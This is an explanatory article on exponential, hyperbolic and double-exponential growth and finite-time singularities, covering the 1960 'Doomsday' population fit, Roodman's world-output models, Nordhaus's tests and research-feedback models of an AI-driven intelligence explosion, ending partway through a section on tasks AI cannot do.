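# Physical limits on super-exponential growth and finite-time singularities

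## What is the difference between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant proportional rate, such as a fixed percentage each year. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and so does a colony of bacteria with plenty of food. Each doubling takes the same amount of time, and the quantity is finite on every date. Growth is super-exponential when the proportional rate itself keeps rising, and it eventually overtakes every exponential. In some equations for super-exponential growth, the quantity passes every finite size before a definite date. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity, and growth that heads for one is singular growth.

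The distinction matters for the idea that AI could cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good's argument doesn't specify a rate of growth. A chain of machines, each designing the next, might fizzle out, grow exponentially or head for a singularity, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the ones after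 it.

### Exponential growth

Write A for the size of the quantity, t for time and dA/dt for the speed at which A is rising. The simplest feedback makes the speed proportional to the size:

dA/dt = kA

Here k is the growth rate, so k = 0.02 per year means 2 per cent a year. To solve the equation, gather everything that contains A on one side, which gives dA/A = k dt, and then add up (integrate) both sides from the starting size A0. The result is ln(A/A0) = kt, where ln is the natural logarithm, and therefore

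A(t) = A0 e^(kt)

A quantity proportional to e^(kt) has doubled when e^(kt) equals 2, which happens after a time of ln 2/k, or about 0.693/k, whatever its starting size. Growing at 2 per cent a year, a population of a hundred and a population of a hundred million both double in 34.7 years, and double again in another 34.7 years.

### Hyperbolic growth

Now suppose that doubling A more than doubles the speed. Economists usually express this by raising A to a power:

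dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

The power 1+ε is the growth exponent. With ε = 0 this is the exponential again. With ε above 0, the growth rate is no longer the constant k. It is kA^ε, which rises as A rises. The solution takes four lines:

1. Separate the variables: A^(−(1+ε)) dA = k dt.
2. Integrate from A0 at time 0 to A at time t: (A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε = kt.
3. Rearrange: A^(−ε) = A0^(−ε) − εkt.
4. Solve for A: A(t) = (A0^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε).

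The infinity comes from line 3. As A grows, A^(−ε) shrinks towards zero. But the right-hand side falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero on a definite date. On that date A is infinite:

t* = 1/(εkA0^ε)

The equation has no solution beyond t*. Doubling k halves the time to the singularity, and a larger starting size also shortens it. A small ε delays the singularity but does not prevent it. With k and A0 both equal to 1, the singularity comes at time 1 for ε = 1, at time 10 for ε = 0.1 and at time 100 for ε = 0.01. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic because of the shape of its graph.

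The easiest case to solve by hand is dA/dt = A², which has the solution A = 1/(1 − t) when A starts at 1. A reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.875, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The table compares this with the exponential dA/dt = A, which starts at the same size and speed.

| Size of A | Time to reach it, dA/dt = A | Time to reach it, dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
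| 4 | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.9375 |
| 1,024 | 6.931 | 0.99902 |
| 1,048,576 | 13.863 | 0.999999 |
| infinity | never | 1 |

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if they shorten quickly enough. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and whose growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33 and the third 8.66. The infinite series 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) adds up to 69.3 years. Sornette and Cauwels compare this to Zeno's arrow, which always has half the remaining distance to cover but still arrives. In hyperbolic growth generally, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the previous one, so the total time is finite whenever ε is above 0.

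Their population's growth rate rises in jumps, once per doubling. If it instead rises smoothly with the population, as in the differential equation, the singularity comes after 1/0.02 = 50 years instead of 69.3. "Doubling time" normally means the time a quantity would take to double at its current growth rate. By that definition, a population growing at 2 per cent a year has a doubling time of 34.65 years, even if acceleration makes it double in 25. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate the difference this makes for ε = 0.39 and a figure of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is the doubling time at the starting growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the singularity comes after 16.65. If 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling, the singularity comes after 19.00 months, more than two months later.

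Sornette and Cauwels plot a hyperbola against an exponential and find that the hyperbola has the gentler slope until near the end. For example, the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t) starts at 1 at time 0 and reaches 100 at time 0.99. An exponential with the same start and end points reaches 10 at time 0.5, when the hyperbola is only at 2. At time 0.9 the exponential is at 66 and the hyperbola at 10. The hyperbola then grows tenfold in the final eleventh of the time, so someone who watched only the first half would have mistaken the exponential for the explosive curve.

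### When faster than exponential still falls short of infinity

Nothing obliges growth to follow a power of A. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, who works on AI governance at Oxford, starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns the current size into a speed. Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), since time is distance divided by speed. Adding up all the steps gives the time for the whole climb:

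t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f to stay positive as A increases, because otherwise A stops growing.

The test gives both earlier results. For f(A) = kA^(1+ε), the integral is 1/(εkA0^ε), the date found above. For f(A) = kA, the integral up to A is ln(A/A0)/k, which grows without limit as A increases. Each tenfold increase takes the same time, and reaching infinity would require infinitely many of them.

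Ord's most useful example lies between the two:

dA/dt = A log A

(The logarithm is again the natural one, and A starts above 1, so that the right-hand side is positive.) The growth rate here is log A. It rises for ever, so the growth is super-exponential. To solve the equation, put u = log A. Then du/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log A = u, which is the plain exponential equation for u. So log A grows exponentially, and A itself grows as

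A(t) = A0^(e^t)

This is double exponential growth. Starting from A = 2, the quantity reaches about 5 × 10^44 at time 5. But it does not meet the blow-up condition, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows slowly but without bound, so A remains finite at every finite time.

A small change in the growth equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Changing A log A to A (log A)² turns the equation for u into du/dt = u², the hyperbolic case worked through earlier, so log A and A both reach infinity in finite time. Changing it to A log A log(log A) instead gives a triple exponential, which has no singularity. Not every curve with a finite-time singularity is a hyperbola. Ord notes that f(A) = e^A produces growth that lags behind any hyperbola until the last instant but still reaches infinity in finite time.

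The power-law equation dA/dt = kA^(1+ε) cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. If a modeller uses it and finds faster-than-exponential growth, the singularity follows from the choice of formula. The equation dA/dt = kA log A avoids the singularity, and Ord offers one way it could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on AI, and let each one's contribution grow with the logarithm of their total number, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Ord also reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of conditions produces this intermediate growth, and that a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would move growth outside that range. The range becomes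 much wider when each cycle of the feedback loop takes time.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and about 3 × 10^12 times after two, but it remains finite at every date, although its early growth could be mistaken for a hyperbola.

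In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is 1/(ε(t* − t)), so the doubling time is proportional to the time remaining before the singularity at t* and falls linearly to zero. In Ord's example, the doubling time goes from 6.9 months to 3.5 and then to 2.3. A hyperbola whose doubling time fell from 6.9 months to 3.5 in one month would reach its singularity a month later. The doubling time in Ord's example keeps falling by smaller amounts and never reaches zero.

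A short run of data, however clean, cannot show whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time. The blow-up condition depends on f over its whole range up to infinity, and faster growth in one part of that range can outweigh slower growth in another. Measurements of the growth so far do favour one formula over another, but predicting a singularity from them requires assuming that the formula continues to hold all the way to infinity.

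### What a ceiling does to the curve

Sornette and Cauwels describe a pair of sheep on an island. At first there is far more grass than the sheep can eat, and the flock grows exponentially. Later the sheep compete for food, growth slows, and the flock settles near the largest number that the island can feed. The usual equation for this is the logistic one:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the upper limit on A. While A is much smaller than K, the bracketed factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. As A approaches K, the factor falls toward zero, and so does the growth rate. The graph is an S-curve that looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off.

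The same bracket also puts a ceiling on hyperbolic growth, which removes the infinity. An example is dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1000), starting from A = 1. At time 0.9, A is 9.8, compared with 10 without the ceiling, a difference too small for ordinary measurements to detect. At time 1, when the equation without a ceiling reaches infinity, A is about 185. It passes 500 at time 1.005 and 990 shortly after 1.010, then levels off below 1,000.

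This curve still rises suddenly, climbing from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths in 0.013 units of time. The logistic curve with the same start, initial speed and ceiling takes 4.4 units, over three hundred times as long. Ord argues more generally that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower height. If the ceiling is many factors of ten above the starting point, a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of sizes.

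Limits on growth can also rise. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* models a population whose carrying capacity rises faster than the population does, as it might if more people invent better ways of growing food. The carrying capacity then never restrains growth, and the model again has a finite-time singularity. A limit permanently ends singular growth only if the growing quantity cannot keep raising the limit.

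### How modellers read the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes growth will reach infinity. Chan and colleagues write that their equations "break down in the limit", where infinite labour would yield infinite progress in finite time. They note that the equations leave out the need to solve some problems in sequence and the limits on how fast physical hardware can run. Similarly, no one expects world population to become infinite on 13 November 2026, the date given by a hyperbola that three researchers fitted to population data in 1960.

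Physicists usually treat a finite-time singularity as a sign of an abrupt change. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As the drop hangs, its neck narrows, which increases the stress on the neck and makes it narrow faster. The equations reach a singularity at roughly the time the real drop falls off, but no physical quantity becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret singularities in population and economic data the same way, as signs of an abrupt change of regime, with friction and finite size rounding off the singularity beforehand. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) surveys such interpretations. On one of them, growth has to slow down before the date of the singularity, so a forecaster should expect it to depart from the curve early.

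A quantity can reach infinity harmlessly if the infinity comes from the scale of measurement. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose the chance of failure on each task falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over one unit of time. The average number of tasks per failure is then 1/(1 − t), the hyperbola in the table above, which becomes infinite at time 1. This only means that the machine has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, and switching to another measure, such as the percentage of tasks done correctly, removes it.

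When the quantity is physical, such as computations per second or the number of working machines, changing the scale does not help, and t* is best treated as the latest time by which something the equation leaves out must have become large enough to matter. The formula for t* contains ε, k and A0 but not the ceiling K, so t* does not indicate how high the curve will get before it bends. In the worked example, a ceiling of a thousand and a ceiling of a billion are both consistent with a singularity at time 1.

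## What has happened when real quantities grew faster than exponentially?

World population grew faster than exponentially for centuries, but it no longer does. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

They began by asking why people might not follow the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in a milk bottle reasonably well. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population might then face fewer hazards and live better, which would raise its growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant. This is the power-law equation with ε = 1/k, and its solution is

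N = K/(t* − t)^k

The data were 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, excluding any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. With k so close to 1, the growth exponent is 2.01, which means the percentage growth rate roughly doubled whenever the population did.

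The formula's predictions seemed to get more accurate over time. By the group's calculation, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula fails for the distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The exact date was a joke, but the paper seriously argued for population control. It agreed with the optimists that technology, which had kept the food supply in pace with population for a hundred generations, would probably do so for three more. It predicted that the great-great-grandchildren of people then alive would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

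### How the forecast turned out

At first, population grew faster than the formula predicted. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, which comes to 1.7 per cent for 1968. The actual rate that year was 2.1 per cent, according to the economist David Roodman, who wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study of long-run growth. The actual rate peaked that year and had halved by 2020. The formula's rate passed 2.1 per cent in late 1979, so from 1980 at the latest the population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. Because population had built up a lead, the total didn't fall below the formula's until around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

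The table compares the formula with a later set of estimates. The early figures are those the economist Michael Kremer used, as listed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999). The later figures come from a summary published by Equitable Growth, an American think tank.

| Year | Formula of 1960 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 16 million | 4 million |
| 1000 BC | 64 million | 50 million |
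| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
| 1850 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 1950 | 2.43 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the singularity, the formula gives 1.7 trillion people. The real figure is a little over 8 billion.

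The stated error of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the formula continued to hold. The formula stopped holding, so the stated error did not show how wrong the forecast could be. The table also shows that a curve that closely fits one set of ancient estimates can fit another poorly. For AD 1, the later estimate is almost 80 per cent above the curve.

### More people, more ideas, more people

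The idea of coalitions against nature explains this precise curve only vaguely. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers a more definite explanation, which combines two assumptions.

The first is that everyone can use the same idea at once. One farmer's use of a plough design does not stop another farmer from using it. If each person has some small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions for everyone to use. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

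The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed. When a better technique raised incomes, more children survived, and population rose until incomes fell back to near subsistence. In the simplest version, population is proportional to the level of technology, so the two grow at the same rate.

Put the assumptions together and the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself:

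dN/dt = cN²

That is the hyperbola of 1960, with a growth exponent of 2. (The argument that AI could speed up AI research uses the same loop, with software in place of people.)

Kremer found that population data going back a million years supported the prediction. But the history of a single world is weak evidence for a cause, because many things rose together, so he also compared societies that could not exchange technology. Those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism better than the shape of the world curve does, because it does not depend on fitting a formula to a single series.

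### What ended the population hyperbola

The loop depends on extra income leading to extra people. Roodman points out that this link has reversed in the last century or so, with women in most of the world now having fewer children as living standards rise. New ideas still raised output, but output no longer raised population as the loop required.

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that population holds steady when the birth rate equals one divided by the average life span. In 1960, that meant cutting births by about half, to just over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports. Growth has slowed but not stopped, partly because people live longer, which lowers the birth rate needed to keep population steady.

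The 1960 paper gives the Earth's land area as 52.7 million square miles, and under its formula the population would reach one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the singularity. The actual population left the curve more than thirty years before that. Falling birth rates ended the hyperbolic growth while there was still plenty of matter, energy and room. A forecaster who had considered only physical limits would have known that growth had to slow, but would have predicted the slowdown decades too late.

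A real fluid, by contrast, cannot reach the infinity, because it consists of molecules. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth at every scale, so they stop describing a real one at the scale of the gaps between its molecules. This holds whether or not the equations' solutions can become singular in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that they can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. As Li and colleagues note, the claim does not cover a fluid without such a force, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it apparently settled but had not finished its evaluation.

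### World output since 10,000 BC

Economic growth continued after people began having fewer children, so a hyperbola might still describe output. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he estimates ε at about 0.55. This makes the growth exponent 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

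In Roodman's model, a plague or a boom affects later growth, whereas an ordinary curve fit treats it as a temporary deviation from a fixed line. A disaster leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so early luck can shift the whole later path. Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one, output went to infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. The model's median date for infinite output, calculated from the same starting point, was AD 1527.

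With the known output of 2019 as the starting point instead, the median date for the singularity was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The chance of never reaching one was 1 in 10^69. A later version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), also gives a median of 2047.

Odds of 1 in 10^69 can't be taken at face value, because they account for the randomness inside the model and the imprecision of its fitted numbers but, as Roodman says, not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. His own checks suggest that it does. For each date in the later part of the series, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared the real figure with the simulated ones. If the model were correct, the real figures would be spread evenly between high and low percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was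 above the 90th percentile because the model didn't predict the industrial revolution, and all four figures since 1990 were low because it didn't predict the steadier growth that followed.

The recent shortfall in growth delays the projected singularity by more than twenty years. On a smooth hyperbola with ε = 0.55 and 28 years left to run, output in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. But it had only doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7 per cent a year. A hyperbola with the same exponent and that growth rate would reach its singularity around 2069.

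Economic theory doesn't rule out this kind of growth. In Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, and growth settles into a steady exponential. Roodman shows that growth tends to become faster than exponential when some output also goes into research. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4 per year. Over the next generation, reinvesting at the same rate triples every input, and output reaches 36. One more generation brings it to 1,764. Solow disliked this kind of result, and joked that it was one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and another for it to pass "any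 stated bound before Christmas".

When Roodman adds depletable natural resources to his model, simulated output surges and then crashes. This shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting that output keeps growing forever, though he does not offer the simulation as a forecast.

### How good are the early data?

All of these fits rely on figures for periods when hardly anyone was counting. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the sources of these figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better archaeological datasets were, if anything, slight evidence against hyperbolic growth. He concluded that the growth rate certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued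 an older trend.

The main alternative to a hyperbola is a series of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, with a jump in the growth rate between them. Garfinkel himself thinks it more likely that growth before the modern era followed no tidy curve. Telling a hyperbola from a series of exponentials requires knowing whether growth sped up *within* the farming era, and the answer is sensitive to the population estimate for AD 1. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in AD 1 was one and a half times the estimate, an error that would not be unusual for an ancient figure, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and growth slowed down.

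Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted most of this in a long reply to Garfinkel but thought it changed little. He argued that discarding the bad data removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration without supporting the alternative. Three exponentials also need more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, and they fit badly after 1500, when the data improve and growth speeds up over several centuries. Roodman objected in his comment that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output (ε = 1), when any ε above 0 gives a singularity.

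He was nevertheless open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, which could still make future growth much faster. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked out the series of exponentials, extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a next era in which the economy doubles in days or weeks.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the distant past. The acceleration after 1500 is well established, but the earlier data are too poor to show whether it was the end of a ten-thousand-year hyperbola or a shift from one steady growth rate to another. A hyperbola would suggest that growth should pick up again on its own, while a series of exponentials would need a new cause to start the next jump.

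### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for the changes that should come before an acceleration in the United States economy, instead of extrapolating a curve. He uses "singularity" to mean growth of more than 20 per cent a year, not infinite output.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Growth depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference. Growth speeds up when it is above 1, because production shifts towards information capital, which the economy can make more of. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after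 about 70 years.

In Nordhaus's equation for the late stage, the growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows as a double exponential. Even this is not a finite-time singularity, because output remains finite at every finite time.

The draft sets out six tests:

| What should happen before the acceleration | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
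| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

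In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Based on the rise of information capital, the date would be more than a century away. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, its tests include wage growth, which should have been speeding up but was slowing down.

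The negative results are more informative than the dates. Nordhaus got the dates by extending recent trends at their current pace, but a model of accelerating growth gives no reason to expect that pace to stay the same. If the model is right, 2100 could easily be too late an estimate. The negative results don't depend on this extrapolation. If the American economy had already been close to explosive growth, its productivity growth should have been rising, and it was not. But the draft's data end in 2015, so they cannot show any effect of the AI systems built since then.

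## Why might AI that improves AI research grow faster than exponentially?

In Kremer's loop, more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people, until richer families stopped having more children. AI research could form a similar loop without births, because a developer whose AI system can do research can run as many copies as its chips allow. Better software would then mean more or better AI researchers, which would write better software. Chan and colleagues describe this loop with an equation that economists already use for research in general. It gives hyperbolic growth whenever a ratio called r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The available estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

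### The research equation

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour, which counts people and AI systems alike by how much research they do. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much faster software improves when labour is added. If λ is 1, twice the labour makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

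The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β)E^λ. If labour is fixed and β = 1, this rate halves each time A doubles. To keep growth steady, labour must double β/λ times for every doubling of A, so each doubling of labour supports r = λ/β doublings of A.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount of research labour is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. The rest is substitution:

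1. Replace E with kA: dA/dt = A^(1−β)(kA)^λ.
2. Collect the powers of A: dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.
3. Divide by A to get the growth rate: cA^(λ−β).

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ − β = β(r − 1). The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Each doubling of software doubles labour, which supports r further doublings of software. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 growth continues at a falling rate.

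Much depends on the assumption that E = kA. It holds exactly if software improves by needing less compute to run, since halving the compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But software can also improve by getting a more capable system out of the same training run, which gives the developer better researchers rather than more of them. To cover this case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". This assumption could underestimate the value of better training, because no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one.

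The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

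### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured growth in research labour by counting the papers published in each field, and measured software progress using existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had been falling. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of λ and β were consistent with both.

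The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval was 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that r has a 90 per cent chance of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values above and below 1, so the data are consistent with research that speeds up and with research that slows down.

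The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting language papers misses the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their software data include only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

They tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, computing power grew at about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. With computing power weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, total research input grew at 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This method has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly. Including it would lower input growth and raise r.

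### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

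A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Li and colleagues use the same λ, β and 4.5 months and find that software quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months, which seems to be shortly before progress becomes ten times faster. This apparent contradiction comes from the ambiguity in "doubling time" described earlier. Li and colleagues apply the 4.5 months to the starting growth rate, while Chan and colleagues apply it to the actual first doubling. Under either convention, progress becomes ten times faster when nine tenths of the time to the singularity has passed.

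| | 4.5 months is the doubling time at the starting growth rate | 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling complete | 3.94 months | 4.50 months |
| Growth ten times as fast | 15.0 months | 17.1 months |
| Singularity | 16.65 months | 19.00 months |

The value of r matters much more than the choice of convention. The next table varies only r. It holds β at 1.01 and uses Li and colleagues' starting growth rate.

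| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107% | never |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.05 | 97% | 10.7 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 32 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 16.65 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 7 months |

When r is just above 1, the singularity is very far off. Li and colleagues prove that if r is uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time can therefore be infinite, even if a singularity is certain.

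Knowing r precisely would not be enough to date the singularity, because ε = β(r − 1) also depends on β. Ho and Whitfill concede that λ and β are hard to estimate separately, and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 1, then β falls to 0.72 and the time until the singularity rises from 16.65 months to about 23.

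The dates would spread further if improvements arrived at random times, a case Li and colleagues also study. A singularity still occurs if and only if r is above 1. If each improvement raises software quality by 10 per cent, their formulas give an average time to the singularity of 17 months, with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months.

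None of these dates is a forecast, because r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues note that this will happen as software approaches computational and physical limits, however distant those are. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also accept that self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth, but they expect friction to turn it into an S-curve, typically long before the singularity. The calibration also starts at today's pace, with no initial jump from suddenly having millions of researchers.

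### When several loops combine

Chan and colleagues' equation has one loop, from software to researchers and back. Growth can also feed on itself through investment, since better technology raises output and output pays for more machines, including machines that do research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derived conditions for explosive growth in economies of this kind. In one of their cases a singularity does not require full automation. Let M be the stock of machines, and keep the number of workers fixed. Leaving out constants, the two equations are

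dA/dt = M^b A^(1−β)

dM/dt = A^s M^a

The exponents a and b measure how much machines contribute to ordinary production and to research, and they rise as machines take over more of the tasks. The exponent s measures how much technology raises output. With a below 1 and β above 0, there is a singularity if

(s/(1 − a)) × (b/β) > 1

The first factor is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the stock of machines rises by 1 per cent. Their product is therefore the effect of one trip round the loop. With s = β = 1, if a and b are both 0.5, the product is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. If both are 0.6, the product is 1.5 and growth reaches infinity in a finite time, even though people still do part of the work.

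*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition for accelerating growth with a square table of numbers. Each entry gives the percentage by which one input's speed of increase rises when another input rises by 1 per cent. The table's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without outside help. For the two equations above, this is equivalent to the product being above 1.

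Loops that are too weak on their own can produce singular growth together. Cunningham and colleagues add up three: better software improves the AI that writes software, revenue buys computing power and data for training, and revenue buys computing power for research. If their strengths were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, each would fall below the threshold of 1, but their total of 1.1 would exceed it. If r is below 1 for software alone, a singularity is therefore still possible, but not a fast one, because the loops that run through revenue need new chips and data centres, which take years to build.

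### Tasks that AI cannot do

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's two equations, machines can replace missing workers fairly easily. This may be harder in research. If AI writes code a thousand times faster but people still have to choose the experiments, choosing experiments soon takes up nearly all the time.

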